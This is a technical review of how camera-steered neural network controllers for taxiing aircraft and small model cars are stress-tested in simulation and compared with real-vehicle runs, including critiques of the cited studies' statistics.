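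Fremont and colleagues describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy, and say a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system.

### Small changes to the image

The X-Plane search varied the scene in front of the camera. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) instead changed the pixels after the simulator produced the image. They looked for the most likely series of small disturbances that would push the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline.

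They trained their own, much smaller network for a Caravan taxiing on runway 04 at Grant County International Airport in Washington state. The network had only 32 hidden units. The system took one picture per second, cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, and shrank the rest to a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. Each pixel was the average of the 16 brightest pixels in its part of the larger image, which preserved the white runway markings.

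The aircraft taxied well in ordinary conditions. The researchers ran 400 simulations under four cloud conditions, at times between 9 am and 3 pm, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres from the centreline and pointing up to 20 degrees away from it. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average and never more than 1.02 metres. These conditions were easier than those in the TaxiNet search, which included early mornings and more extreme starting positions.

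Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a search program by trial and error to control the disturbances instead of the aircraft. At each step, the program sets δ, the most any pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1. Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, then finds the pixel changes within that limit that move the steering command furthest in the chosen direction. The program therefore chooses one number per step instead of 128 pixel changes.

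The program receives a score of log p(a) for each disturbance a, where p(a) is its assumed probability. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a large penalty, which increases with how far the aircraft was from failing. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most probable series of disturbances that causes a failure gets the highest total score. Julian and colleagues assumed that the disturbances were independent and normally distributed, with small ones more likely than large ones.

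They tried two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of choices from one starting position, took 1 to 6 hours. Deep Q-learning, which trains a second network to choose disturbances from any starting position, took 24 to 36 hours.

When the tree search could use only the largest allowed disturbance to the left or right, it found no failure at a limit of 0.027. At 0.028 it found a series of 26 disturbances that drove the aircraft off the taxiway, and at 0.04, 11 were enough. At 0.035, steady disturbances in one direction did not cause a failure. The successful series turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. When the search could also use weaker disturbances, it made the aircraft swing back and forth across the line with growing force. Random disturbances at the same limit never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centre, even though the researchers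 tried 5,000 patterns for each image and used the most harmful one.

The disturbances tended to darken the lines along the edges of the taxiway. They also had a much greater effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. To check this, Julian and colleagues applied the disturbances from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway when it did not.

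The exact pixel patterns are unlikely to occur on a real runway, because Marabou calculated each one to disrupt this network as much as possible. The assumed probabilities are also questionable because they treat disturbances as independent, while a real skid mark or dirty lens affects many images in a row. The weakness between dashes is a more useful prediction, since testers could steer a real aircraft across the line at a dash and then at a gap and compare the network's errors. Julian and colleagues suggest using a real aircraft to check X-Plane's accuracy, but leave this to future work.

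### Monitors that slow or stop the aircraft

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and add a separate system to prevent an accident. Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota built such a system for Boeing's taxiing software under the DARPA programme. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's cross-track error without using the network:

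- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time, and is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and can correct the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate, and takes over if both GPS and vision are unavailable.

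Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. If the estimated or predicted position becomes unsafe, the system slows or stops the aircraft. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway.

To demonstrate the system, the team deliberately trained two networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then steered at 4 pm, while the other was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

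This demonstration was almost certainly a simulation. Cofer's slides list the time of day as a setting and mention no run with a physical aircraft, and the project's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal refers to a "simulated defect" in the learned component. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how well the monitors would work with real GPS errors and worn runway markings. The choice of sensor also matters, because at a runway crossing the vision monitor could lose track of the painted line when the network does, while the GPS monitor would be unaffected.

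### Tests with real aircraft

The DARPA programme's manager told Inside Defense that companies would be able to test their algorithms on Boeing equipment, including a modified Cessna. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) reports a 2021 demonstration with a real Caravan at Grant County, the airport in the taxiing simulations. But the learned component in that test used position data to plan routes around another aircraft and did not steer by camera. The researchers left the flight results for a separate paper.

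Boeing tested automatic taxiing with a Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California in 2025. According to Boeing (2025), engineers in a trailer converted air traffic control instructions into digital messages and sent them to the aircraft. The crew confirmed the messages and either taxied manually or switched on the automatic system, which combined the instructions with sensor data. NASA says the aircraft could follow the instructions to the runway without further pilot input. The test site was much quieter than a busy airport, so the team simulated the activity of one.

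These tests show that Boeing's automatic system could taxi a real aircraft under pilot supervision. Neither organisation reports how many runs the team made, how closely the aircraft followed the centreline or how often the pilot had to intervene. They also do not say whether the system used any part of TaxiNet. Boeing said in June 2025 that it was still analysing the data.

Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the tests were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on how to regulate safety-related AI. Boeing's announcement of the partnership describes a machine-learning system that detects objects and runway markings and passes the information to a control system for the nose wheel, thrust and brakes. EASA used the taxiing system as an example in its AI guidance, and EASA (2025) scheduled a session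 on the project, called BEACON, at a conference that August. The agency does not appear to have published a final report, but one may still follow, since it released a public version of a 136-page report after an earlier partnership with the Swiss company Daedalean.

Joby Aviation has also automated the Caravan. A US Air Force photo caption from July 2025 says that Joby's version can taxi, take off, fly and land autonomously. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it flew 3,199 miles without control inputs from its safety pilot. Neither source compares the aircraft's behaviour with matching simulations.

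No one has published a replay of any of the X-Plane counterexamples on a real aircraft, so it is still unknown whether the TaxiNet failures are genuine or spurious.

### Which failures should recur on a real runway

A physical test would first have to show that the network works in easy conditions, such as a clear late morning on a well-marked stretch of runway. A network trained only on X-Plane images might fail everywhere on a real runway, in which case a failure in the afternoon would not be evidence that shadows were the cause. The testers would also need an accurate position from a source other than the camera, such as high-precision GPS. They could give that position to the steering controller, repeating the test that traced the failure to the network in simulation. If the real aircraft stayed on the line with GPS but not with the network's estimates, the network would be the cause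 of the failure on the real runway too.

The failure at the runway crossing seems the most likely to recur on the real runway, because it comes from missing markings instead of subtle details of lighting. A photograph would show whether the real markings continue through the crossing. If they do, X-Plane's model of the runway is wrong and the failure is probably spurious. If they are missing, the network will probably make large errors there, but the real aircraft might not veer off by 30 metres or in the same direction, because without a line to follow, the network's estimate may depend on cracks, tyre marks and other details that the simulator does not reproduce. A low-speed run through the crossing, with a pilot ready to brake, would show whether the failure recurs.

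The shadow failure also has a good chance of recurring. A simulator can accurately calculate where the shadow falls from the sun's position and the aircraft's shape. Runway 04 points roughly northeast, so an aircraft taxiing in that direction in the afternoon has the sun behind it and its shadow ahead. The main uncertainty is how dark and sharp the shadow would look to a real camera. A replay would also have to match the date, which was not among the six parameters but affects the shadow's length and direction.

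A passing cloud largely removes the shadow, so the testers could measure the shadow's effect on the real runway by comparing runs a few minutes apart on the same afternoon, with and without direct sun. Clouds also darken the whole scene, so the testers would need to repeat the comparison in the late morning, when the shadow is outside the picture. If cloud improved the network's estimates only in the afternoon, the shadow would be the likely cause of the errors. A handful of runs could be enough if the effect is as strong as in X-Plane. For example, if all five sunny runs failed and all five cloudy runs passed, chance alone would produce such a clear split only once in 252 times.

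The early-morning failure is the hardest to predict. A real camera can compensate for dim light with a longer exposure or by amplifying the signal, so its images may be brighter, noisier or more blurred than X-Plane's. Testers could first have a pilot taxi along the centreline several times between sunrise and mid-morning while the camera records, then compare the network's estimates with GPS. If the estimates were consistently wrong by more than 1.5 metres or 2.5 degrees, the aircraft would break the requirement, according to the steering equations. Smaller or briefer errors would need a closed-loop test, in which the network steers.

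## A small car and its digital twin under disturbed images

A small indoor car needs only a printed mat and a charged battery, whereas a replay on a runway needs an aircraft, a pilot and an airport. The car can also drive off the mat without hurting anyone. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021, revised 2022), Stocco and colleagues ran 321 matched pairs of one-lap drives, with one drive of each pair in a simulator and the other on a real car that steered by camera.

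### Four kinds of small car

Small cars also allow research at universities that could never run a full-size one. Li, Auerbach and Okhrin (2024), in *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars*, point out that strict rules on road testing keep smaller institutions out of the field. The Donkey Car's price and most of the technical details in this table come from their survey. The prices for the other three cars are more recent and come from *NeoRacer* (Bandyopadhyay, Mehta and colleagues, 2026).

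| Platform | Main sensors | Steering | Simulators | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Car (1:10 or 1:16) | Camera; others optional | Front wheels turn | Gym-Donkeycar | About $350 |
| DeepRacer (1:18) | Camera; second camera and LiDAR optional | Front wheels turn | Amazon's own, based on Gazebo | $399 until sales ended |
| Duckietown | Camera, distance sensor, wheel encoders | Left and right wheels turn at different speeds | Gazebo, Gym-Duckietown | From $429 as a kit, $1,098 assembled |
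| F1TENTH (1:10) | LiDAR; camera optional | Front wheels turn | Gazebo, F1TENTH Gym | About $3,800 in parts, $6,000 assembled |

F1TENTH, now called RoboRacer, is the most powerful of the four, but its main sensor is LiDAR. *TEACar* (2026) argues that the platform's hardware and cost may be excessive for vision research. Duckietown's cars use a camera but steer by driving their left and right wheels at different speeds, so they don't turn the way a car does.

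DeepRacer learns by trial and error, and only in simulation, because the real car cannot score its own driving. It also depended on Amazon, whose cloud division, AWS, stopped selling the car and closed the hosted service in December 2025 but released the software as open source. Crowe (2025), in *AWS RoboMaker shuts down after failing to gain traction*, reports that the cloud simulation service behind DeepRacer had already closed by September 2025.

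Stocco and colleagues chose the Donkey Car because it had a simulator, an active community and software for learning from recorded human driving. They estimated that the car and track would cost about $500. The exact car may now be harder to find, since *DART* (2024) reports that the model vehicles listed in the Donkey Car instructions were no longer available.

The one-sixteenth-scale car in the study reached 1.4 metres per second. In car lengths per second, that is equivalent to a full-size car travelling at 22 metres per second (80 km/h), but the forces do not match. Sideways acceleration in a bend is v²/r, so if speed and radius both shrink sixteenfold, the acceleration does too. The small car can therefore take bends that would make a full-size car skid at the equivalent speed. If all its dimensions shrink sixteenfold, its mass shrinks about 4,000-fold, so it has very little momentum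 to carry it off the road.

The camera sits close to the floor, where a crease in the mat or the reflection of a ceiling lamp can take up much of the image. An indoor track has no low sun, so the afternoon shadow that disrupted TaxiNet in simulation could not have occurred. The researchers left out traffic so that any failure had to come from lane keeping, but this also ruled out the indecision around a pedestrian that caused most of the unsafe runs at GoMentum. Li and colleagues say that these platforms are for research on small cars, and that transferring the techniques to full-size vehicles is not the goal.

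### Matching the car and its twin

The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. Stocco and colleagues built the simulated version from a high-resolution photograph of the real one. They gave the simulated camera the same height, 160-degree field of view and rate of 21 images per second as the real camera. They calibrated the steering so that the strongest command turned the wheels by 25 degrees in both environments, and kept the throttle constant.

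The tests covered three network designs. DAVE-2 comes from the chip company Nvidia, while Chauffeur and Epoch come from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. Chauffeur bases each command on features from the previous 100 images, or nearly five seconds of driving.

A person drove 30 laps of each track with a joystick, and the networks learned to copy the steering. The researchers trained each of the three designs once on simulated images and once on real ones, which gave six networks. Each network then drove 50 laps in the environment it was trained in without leaving the track.

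### Estimating the car's position from its own images

The simulator records the cross-track error exactly. The real Donkey Car records only images, steering and throttle, so Stocco and colleagues trained another network to estimate the cross-track error from the camera image.

Such a network needs thousands of images with known positions, which are much easier to collect in a simulator than on a real track. The researchers drove the simulated car along five paths spaced from one edge of the track to the other and recorded 5,362 images with their positions. They then used CycleGAN, a generative network that translates images from one style to another, to make them look as if they came from the real camera. They trained the position network on the translated images and the simulator's exact positions.

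To test the estimates, the researchers placed the real car by hand along the same five paths and took 6,638 photographs. The estimates were off by 2.34 centimetres on average, about 4% of the track's width.

The network's position estimates are accurate enough to compare typical driving, but may not be accurate enough to tell whether the car just crossed the edge. A run counted as off the road when the centre of the car was more than 26 centimetres from the centreline. The outermost path in both the training and the test images was about 23 centimetres out, so the network had no examples beyond the limit it had to detect. The gap of about 3 centimetres between that path and the limit is also roughly the average error.

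The 2.34 centimetres may be optimistic for a moving car, because the test photographs were taken from a stationary one. The test set may also overlap with CycleGAN's training set. Stocco and colleagues describe the test images as additional data, but the two sets are nearly the same size, with 6,639 real images in the training set and 6,638 in the test set. If they overlap, CycleGAN had already learned what the shared images look like.

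### Similar steering, different paths

During the undisturbed laps, the steering commands had similar distributions in simulation and on the real car for all three designs. This is limited evidence that the simulation matches the real car. Every lap of a closed track adds up to one full turn, so the average steering has to be similar. A distribution also doesn't show the order of the commands, so a car that makes every turn a fraction of a second late has almost the same distribution but follows a different path.

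The distributions of cross-track error differed statistically significantly between the real and simulated cars for all three designs, although the difference was negligible in size for Epoch, small for DAVE-2 and large for Chauffeur. The real car's path had sharper angles and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that this is because real images are noisier and the real car takes time to respond to a command, while the simulated one responds at once.

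Errors in the position estimates could also explain some of the jaggedness. The car moved less than 7 centimetres between images, so estimates that were 2 centimetres too far left in one image and 2 centimetres too far right in the next would make a smooth path look jagged. The researchers could have checked this by estimating the simulated car's position from translated images too, then comparing the result with its true path.

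The networks were also less certain on the real car. The researchers measured uncertainty as the variance in the steering commands computed for the same image when a different random part of the network was switched off each time. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the higher uncertainty explains the different paths. However, Epoch had the largest increase in uncertainty but the smallest difference in path, and Chauffeur had the largest difference in path with only a small increase in uncertainty.

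The researchers concluded that a network's outputs on individual images are not enough to predict how it will drive. In a follow-up with the same kind of car and track, *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023), they viewed such model-level tests more favourably. They examined the three seconds before a car left the road. Nobody had recorded the correct steering for those images, so for each one they found the most similar image in the training laps and used the human driver's steering from that moment. If the network's average error was at least 2.5 degrees, they counted a model-level failure.

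For the two designs in the follow-up, this verdict matched the car's behavior in 94% and 100% of simulated cases, and in 83% and 86% of physical ones. Of the 11 physical mismatches, 9 were false alarms in which the network steered differently from the human but the car stayed on the road. The method still depends on closed-loop driving, because the researchers needed to know when the car failed before they could choose which three seconds to examine.

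### Nineteen corruptions at five strengths

All six networks could drive a normal lap, so the researchers tried to make them fail by altering each camera image before it reached the network. They used 19 standard corruptions that imitate problems such as noise, motion blur, fog and low contrast. Each corruption had five strengths, which gave 285 tests across the three network designs. The researchers ran each test once in simulation and once on the real car.

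They recorded milder failures, in which the car left the track but recovered and finished the lap, and severe failures, in which it did not return to the track. The following counts sum their results over the three designs.

| Corruption | Tests | Simulated failures | Physical failures | Severe, simulated | Severe, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 | 36 | 57 |
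| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 285 | 197 | 206 | 152 | 191 |

Stocco and colleagues report that failures were more frequent on the real car, but the difference is only 9 tests out of 285, which could easily be chance. The difference in severe failures is much clearer, with 191 on the real car and 152 in simulation. The simulated car left the track and recovered in 45 tests, the real car in only 15. Errors in the position estimates cannot explain the extra severe failures, because a car that has left the track for good is plain to see.

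Blur and changes in brightness, contrast or saturation account for nearly all the extra severe failures. This may be because real images already contain some blur and uneven light, so the same filter leaves less usable detail than in a clean simulated image.

To compare individual pairs, the researchers gave each run a severity score. A pass scored 0, a mild failure 2 to 6 and a severe failure 11 to 15, with higher scores for failures earlier in the lap. The two scores were equal in 165 pairs (58%), the real car did worse in 76 (27%) and the simulated car did worse in 44 (15%). The researchers conclude that nearly 60% of the tests carry over from the simulator to the real car.

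The 58% includes shared passes and excludes pairs in which both cars failed but in different parts of the track. The study does not print the four pass/fail outcomes separately, but its other results almost determine them:

| | Real car fails | Real car passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation fails | About 181 | About 18 | About 199 |
| Simulation passes | 25 | 61 | 86 |
| Total | 206 | 79 | 285 |

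The figures could be off by a few tests, because the study reports 86 simulated passes in its comparison with physical results, but its failure counts imply 88.

By this count, the two cars agreed on pass or fail in about 85% of the tests. Both failed so often that chance alone would produce about 59% agreement, so the simulated results did help predict the real ones. About 91% of the simulated failures recurred on the real car. Simulated passes were less reliable, since 25 of the 86 (29%) became failures on the real car. Sohail and colleagues found the same pattern with their rover.

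In about 61 of the 165 pairs with equal scores, both cars passed. In the other 104 or so, both failed in the same way and in the same part of the lap. In the remaining 77 or so pairs where both cars failed, they failed in different ways or places, so a simulated run may correctly predict that the real car will fail without showing how or where.

### One pattern added to every image

The corruptions were general filters that took no account of the network. Stocco and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, the universal adversarial perturbation. An attacker who has the network and its training images calculates one faint pattern that pushes the steering left or right when added to any image. In the attack on the simulated taxiing aircraft, Julian and colleagues instead calculated new pixel changes for every image.

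The researchers tested 12 versions of the attack on each design. They varied the direction and strength, and applied the pattern either throughout the lap or only near a bend.

| Design | Simulated failures | Physical failures |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The severity score was the same in simulation and on the real car in 20 of the 36 pairs (56%), and worse in simulation in the other 16 (44%). Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images vary more than simulated ones, which makes it harder for one fixed pattern to work on all of them. They conclude that engineers can rely on simulation alone to test such attacks.

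The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Any attacks that work on the real car but not in the simulator would appear among the simulated passes, and there were only four, all from Chauffeur. None of the four failed physically, but with so few tests, the true share of simulated passes that fail on the real car could be as high as 60%. Twelve of the 20 matching pairs came from DAVE-2, which failed as badly as possible every time, so those pairs could not have revealed a difference.

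The two cars also faced different patterns, because the researchers calculated each pattern from the training images of the network under attack. Chauffeur's perfect record on the real car could equally mean that real images protect a network or that the calculation happened to produce a weak pattern for that network.

### Two networks for every design

The simulated and real cars ran separately trained networks, so some of the disagreement between the cars may come from the training. Even two networks trained on the same images can respond differently to fog or blur, because training is partly random. The researchers could have measured this effect by training several networks of each design in each environment and comparing them.

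The results suggest that the choice of network matters at least as much as the environment. In simulation, image corruptions caused 57 failures in DAVE-2, 63 in Chauffeur and 77 in Epoch, out of 95 tests each. On the real car, the figures were 66, 68 and 72. Epoch failed slightly less often on the real car than in simulation, while the other two failed more often. The ranking was the same in both environments, so an engineer choosing the network most resistant to corruption would have picked DAVE-2 from either set of results. However, DAVE-2 had 20 fewer failures than Epoch in simulation and only 6 fewer on the real car.

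The 2023 follow-up comes closer to testing a single network. The researchers took 31 recorded drives on the real track, translated the images into the simulator's style, and gave both versions to networks trained on real images. The average steering error changed by less than 2.5 degrees in 90% of the drives for Chauffeur, but in only 39% for the other design, Autumn. The tests used fixed images, so they do not show whether either network would have kept the car on the track.

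The disturbances were also digital in both environments. The real car was never tested in physical fog, in dimmed light or with a smeared lens. A fog filter whitens the image regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A filter applied after the picture is taken also leaves out the camera's own adjustments to dim light. The experiment therefore compares the effects of the same software filter on real and simulated images, and it probably understates the disagreement that real weather or lighting would cause.

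### Choosing which simulated passes to check

Twenty-five of the 86 tests passed in simulation failed on the real car. To find such cases without driving all 86, Stocco and colleagues proposed using the network's uncertainty in simulation as a guide. An engineer should repeat a passed test on the real car if the network's uncertainty about its steering was very high, but could skip the physical run if it was low.

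They set the cut-off at the median uncertainty for each network and got these results:

| | Failed on the real car | Passed on the real car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain: drive it | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Confident: skip it | 4 | 40 | 44 |

Half of the 42 selected tests failed on the real car, compared with 9% of the skipped ones. Picking 42 tests at random would have caught about 12 of the 25 failures on average, instead of 21.

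Most of this success came from DAVE-2, which failed 14 of the 18 selected tests and only 2 of the 19 skipped ones. Chauffeur failed 6 of 15 selected tests and 2 of 15 skipped ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in five. Epoch had only one such failure, so it provides almost no evidence.

The researchers calculated the median from the same simulations they then sorted, so the method was bound to skip about half of the tests, whatever the real car did. They also tried cross-track error as a guide and dropped it when it did not work, so the same results helped them choose uncertainty. A fairer trial would fix the measure and the cut-off first, then apply them to new corruptions or another track. It should also include the simpler rule of driving the strongest corruptions first, which might find just as many failures because stronger corruptions probably make a network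 less certain.

Stocco and colleagues report 5% missed failures for the method, which is 4 of all 86 tests. The real car failed in 25 tests, so the method missed 16% of the physical failures. All four were among the 21 severe failures, in which the car left the track and did not return.

They also claim to have saved about 12.8 hours, at an average of five minutes per physical test. Forty-four tests at five minutes each take less than 3.7 hours, and even all 86 would take about 7.2 hours. The published figures match what you get by multiplying each network's percentage of skipped tests (51, 50 and 53) by five minutes, as if each network had faced 100 tests.

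## One small car tested in four settings

Stocco and colleagues showed that results differed between a simulated and a real Donkey Car, but they could not tell why, because the images, the motion and the networks all differed too. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) used the same type of car to separate the causes. They ran the same controllers in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully physical tests, introducing real motion first and then real images in steps.

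In one scenario, a camera-guided network completed every physical run and failed every simulated one, while the opposite happened in another room. Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as physical tests in every scenario, partly because most of a mixed-reality image comes from the real camera.

### Two controllers and two tracks

The car had a forward-facing camera and a time-of-flight sensor (called a LiDAR in the study), which measures distance by timing reflected light. The time-of-flight sensor produces a depth image of 256 by 192 pixels, each holding a distance of up to 5 metres.

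The first controller was an end-to-end network of the DAVE-2 design. It learned to copy the steering recorded over 50 laps of the real track in the first room, with obstacles in varying places. Adding mirror images of the recordings brought the training set to nearly 180,000 examples. All came from the real camera, so the network had processed no simulated images before the tests.

The second controller used only depth and had no learned parts. It turned each depth pixel into a point in space, grouped neighbouring points into obstacles and chose a path around them. Ordinary control code then followed the path. The controller got the car's position from the motion-capture system, or from the simulator in the fully simulated tests. Its results are not evidence about camera images, but because its stages were separate, the researchers could bypass perception and test the rest alone.

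The first room was a robotics lab with little in the background. Its track measured 4 by 4 metres and had five right-hand and two left-hand bends, with white edge lines 10 centimetres wide and a dotted centreline. The second room was larger and visually cluttered. Its track had edge lines only 3 centimetres wide, no centreline and a floor of a different colour. The researchers set up three scenarios:

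- N1, in the first room, had two obstacles on straight stretches shortly after bends, where the car could see them in good time.
- N2, in the same room, had one obstacle on a bend and another immediately after it, which left less time and space to react.
- G, in the second room, had one obstacle on a straight and one partly hidden on a curve.

### How the real car and the simulator exchange data

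In software-in-the-loop testing, the whole cycle runs inside the Donkey Car simulator. The researchers rebuilt both tracks from the measured lane edges and covered the ground with photographs of the real floors. They also added a simulated depth sensor with the same resolution as the real one.

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the simulator needs the real car's position. Four infrared cameras at the corners of the track detect reflective markers on the car and the obstacles, and the tracking software computes their positions 100 times a second. When the researchers used the system to measure the distance between two markers 240 millimetres apart, the result was off by 0.4 millimetres on average. The simulator moves its copy of the car to the measured position and renders the view in about 12.5 milliseconds. A workstation then computes the command, in about 15 milliseconds for the camera network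 and 20 for the depth controller, and sends it to the real car by Wi-Fi.

Mixed reality adds the real sensor data. The car sends its images to the workstation, and the simulator renders only the virtual objects, from the same viewpoint. Each pixel of a rendered camera image has an opacity α between 0 and 1, and the software blends the two pictures pixel by pixel:

blended = α × virtual + (1 − α) × real.

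Where there is no virtual object, α is 0 and the real picture remains. For depth images, the software keeps the smaller of the real and virtual distances. A virtual box 1 metre away therefore hides a real wall 3 metres away, but a real chair half a metre away hides the box. The camera blending doesn't compare distances, so a virtual object would cover a real one in front of it.

The virtual object also has to appear where a real one would. The researchers placed real and virtual obstacles in matching positions and drew a box around each in the camera image. They divided the area shared by the two boxes by the total area they covered, which gives 1 for a perfect match. A single obstacle scored between 0.68 and 0.90, depending on its distance. Pairs of obstacles placed side by side scored 0.75 at 40 centimetres but only 0.29 at 160 centimetres. Lens distortion near the edges of the picture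 is one likely cause. Mixed reality is therefore least accurate for obstacles that are far away and off to one side, as obstacles on a bend are when they first appear.

### Failures by scenario

A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The distances in brackets measure how far the car's path was from its path in the physical runs.

| Controller and scenario | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
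|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, N1 | 0 of 5 (0.53 m) | 0 of 5 (0.43 m) | 0 of 5 (0.27 m) | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, N2 | 5 of 5 (3.25 m) | 5 of 5 (3.55 m) | 0 of 5 (0.30 m) | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, G | 0 of 3 (3.73 m) | Not run | 3 of 3 (0.40 m) | 3 of 3 |
| Depth, N1 | 0 of 5 (0.31 m) | 0 of 5 (0.32 m) | 0 of 5 (0.19 m) | 0 of 5 |
| Depth, N2 | 0 of 8 (1.37 m) | 2 of 8 (1.49 m) | 4 of 8 (0.84 m) | 4 of 8 |
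| Depth, G | 0 of 3 (0.37 m) | Not run | 0 of 3 (0.15 m) | 0 of 3 |

In N2, the camera network failed in simulation but not on the physical track. It left the lane while avoiding an obstacle, on average 44% of the way around the track in software-in-the-loop and 43% in vehicle-in-the-loop, which suggests that it failed at the same place in both. With real images and virtual obstacles it completed every run, as it did on the physical track. Failing all five simulated runs and none of the five physical runs is unlikely to be chance. Five successful runs are still weak evidence that the real car is safe, because the true failure rate could be as high as 52%.

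In the new room, the real car left its lane in all three runs, after 37% of the track on average, but the simulated car completed all three. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator's unchanging visuals hid the difference between the rooms. The simulated track had the new floor and lane markings, but the study does not mention a rebuilt background. The clutter may therefore have caused the network's errors on the real track but been missing from the simulated one. The narrower lines and missing centreline are less likely causes because the simulated track had the same markings, although they may look different through a real camera.

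With the depth controller, simulation again missed failures. In N2, the real car twice hit an obstacle and twice left its lane, while the simulated car completed all eight runs. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing produced two failures that the real car did not have, a collision with a different obstacle and a lane departure in a different part of the track.

Mixed reality matched the physical runs better, with two collisions and two lane departures. The researchers report that the collisions happened at the same obstacle and the lane departures at slightly different places. Judging by the completion figures, the difference was larger. The eight physical runs covered an average of 62% of the track, and the eight mixed-reality runs covered 75%. Four runs in each group finished the track, so the other four must have failed after an average of 24% of the track in the physical runs and 50% in mixed reality.

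Eight runs are also too few to rank the settings by failure rate. The exact 95% confidence interval is 16% to 84% for 4 failures out of 8, and 3% to 65% for 2 out of 8. In N1 and N2, the researchers made at least five physical runs and continued until four had succeeded. A scenario in which the real car always failed could never have met that condition, so the design favoured scenarios the car could sometimes complete. They dropped the rule in the new room, where each controller had three runs.

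### What the path distances measure

The distances in the table are Fréchet distances. A common illustration is a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed or pause but not to turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both walk from start to finish. In symbols, if A and B are the two paths, and a and b describe how far along each path the two walkers are at time t, then

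d(A, B) = the smallest achievable value, over all a and b that never run backwards, of the largest ‖A(a(t)) − B(b(t))‖.

This is the Skorokhod distance used in the pedestrian tests, but without the penalty for differences in timing. If two cars follow the same line and one drives at half the speed of the other, the distance between them is zero.

The distance measure compares both paths all the way to their ends, so a run that stops early is far from a complete one, even if the two cars followed the same line up to that point. That probably explains the largest distances in the table, which mostly repeat the pass/fail result. In N2, the simulated camera car failed less than halfway around a track 4 metres across, and its path was 3.25 metres from the physical one. In the new room, the real car stopped early and the simulated one finished, with a distance of 3.73 metres.

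The N1 runs show more about the shape of the paths because all of them were complete. Using a real car with the camera network reduced the distance from 0.53 to 0.43 metres, and adding real images reduced it to 0.27. For the depth controller, the real car made almost no difference (0.31 and 0.32 metres), while real depth images reduced the distance to 0.19. Two physical runs also differ, by an amount the study does not report, so some or all of the 0.27 metres could be the car's ordinary variation.

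### Replacing the sensor with the true obstacle positions

To find out why the depth controller failed in N2, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. They bypassed obstacle detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, leaving the rest of the controller unchanged. They did eight runs this way with the real car and eight in simulation.

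| Obstacle positions in N2 | Physical failures | Simulated failures | Distance between simulated and physical paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.37 m |
| True positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.25 m |

The physical failures disappeared. If detection had played no part, all four failures would have fallen by chance among the eight runs with the sensor about one time in 26. This is good but not overwhelming evidence that the real car failed because it detected obstacles badly or too late. The simulated sensor gave cleaner data, so the problem did not appear in simulation. Fremont and colleagues did a similar test on the simulated aircraft, which met its requirement once the steering controller received the true position. Here the researchers also ran the test on a real vehicle.

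The drop from 1.37 to 0.25 metres is harder to interpret because the ablation also changed the physical runs used for comparison. Half of the original runs ended early, while all of the new ones were complete. If the four original pairs in which both cars finished were about 0.3 metres apart, as in N1, the other four would have to average about 2.4 metres to give the published 1.37. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the real car finishing its runs, with little change in the simulated path. Lambertenghi and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that simulated motion matches real motion closely when perception plays no part.

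The 0.25 metres is still useful on its own. When given the true obstacle positions, the simulated and real cars took similar paths through the harder scenario and passed every time. For this controller at this speed, errors in the simulated motion were too small to change the outcome.

### The same commands on the real and simulated cars

The researchers also measured actuation directly by replaying recorded commands. The table shows the main results, averaged over the tested throttle or steering settings. The last two columns give the published differences from the real car.

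| Measurement | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled at constant throttle | 2.87 m | +0.87 m | −0.01 m |
| Average speed at constant throttle | 0.61 m/s | −0.43 m/s | −0.07 m/s |
| Radius of left turns | 1.79 m | −0.81 m | 0.00 m |
| Radius of right turns | 1.14 m | −0.16 m | 0.00 m |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | +0.05 m |

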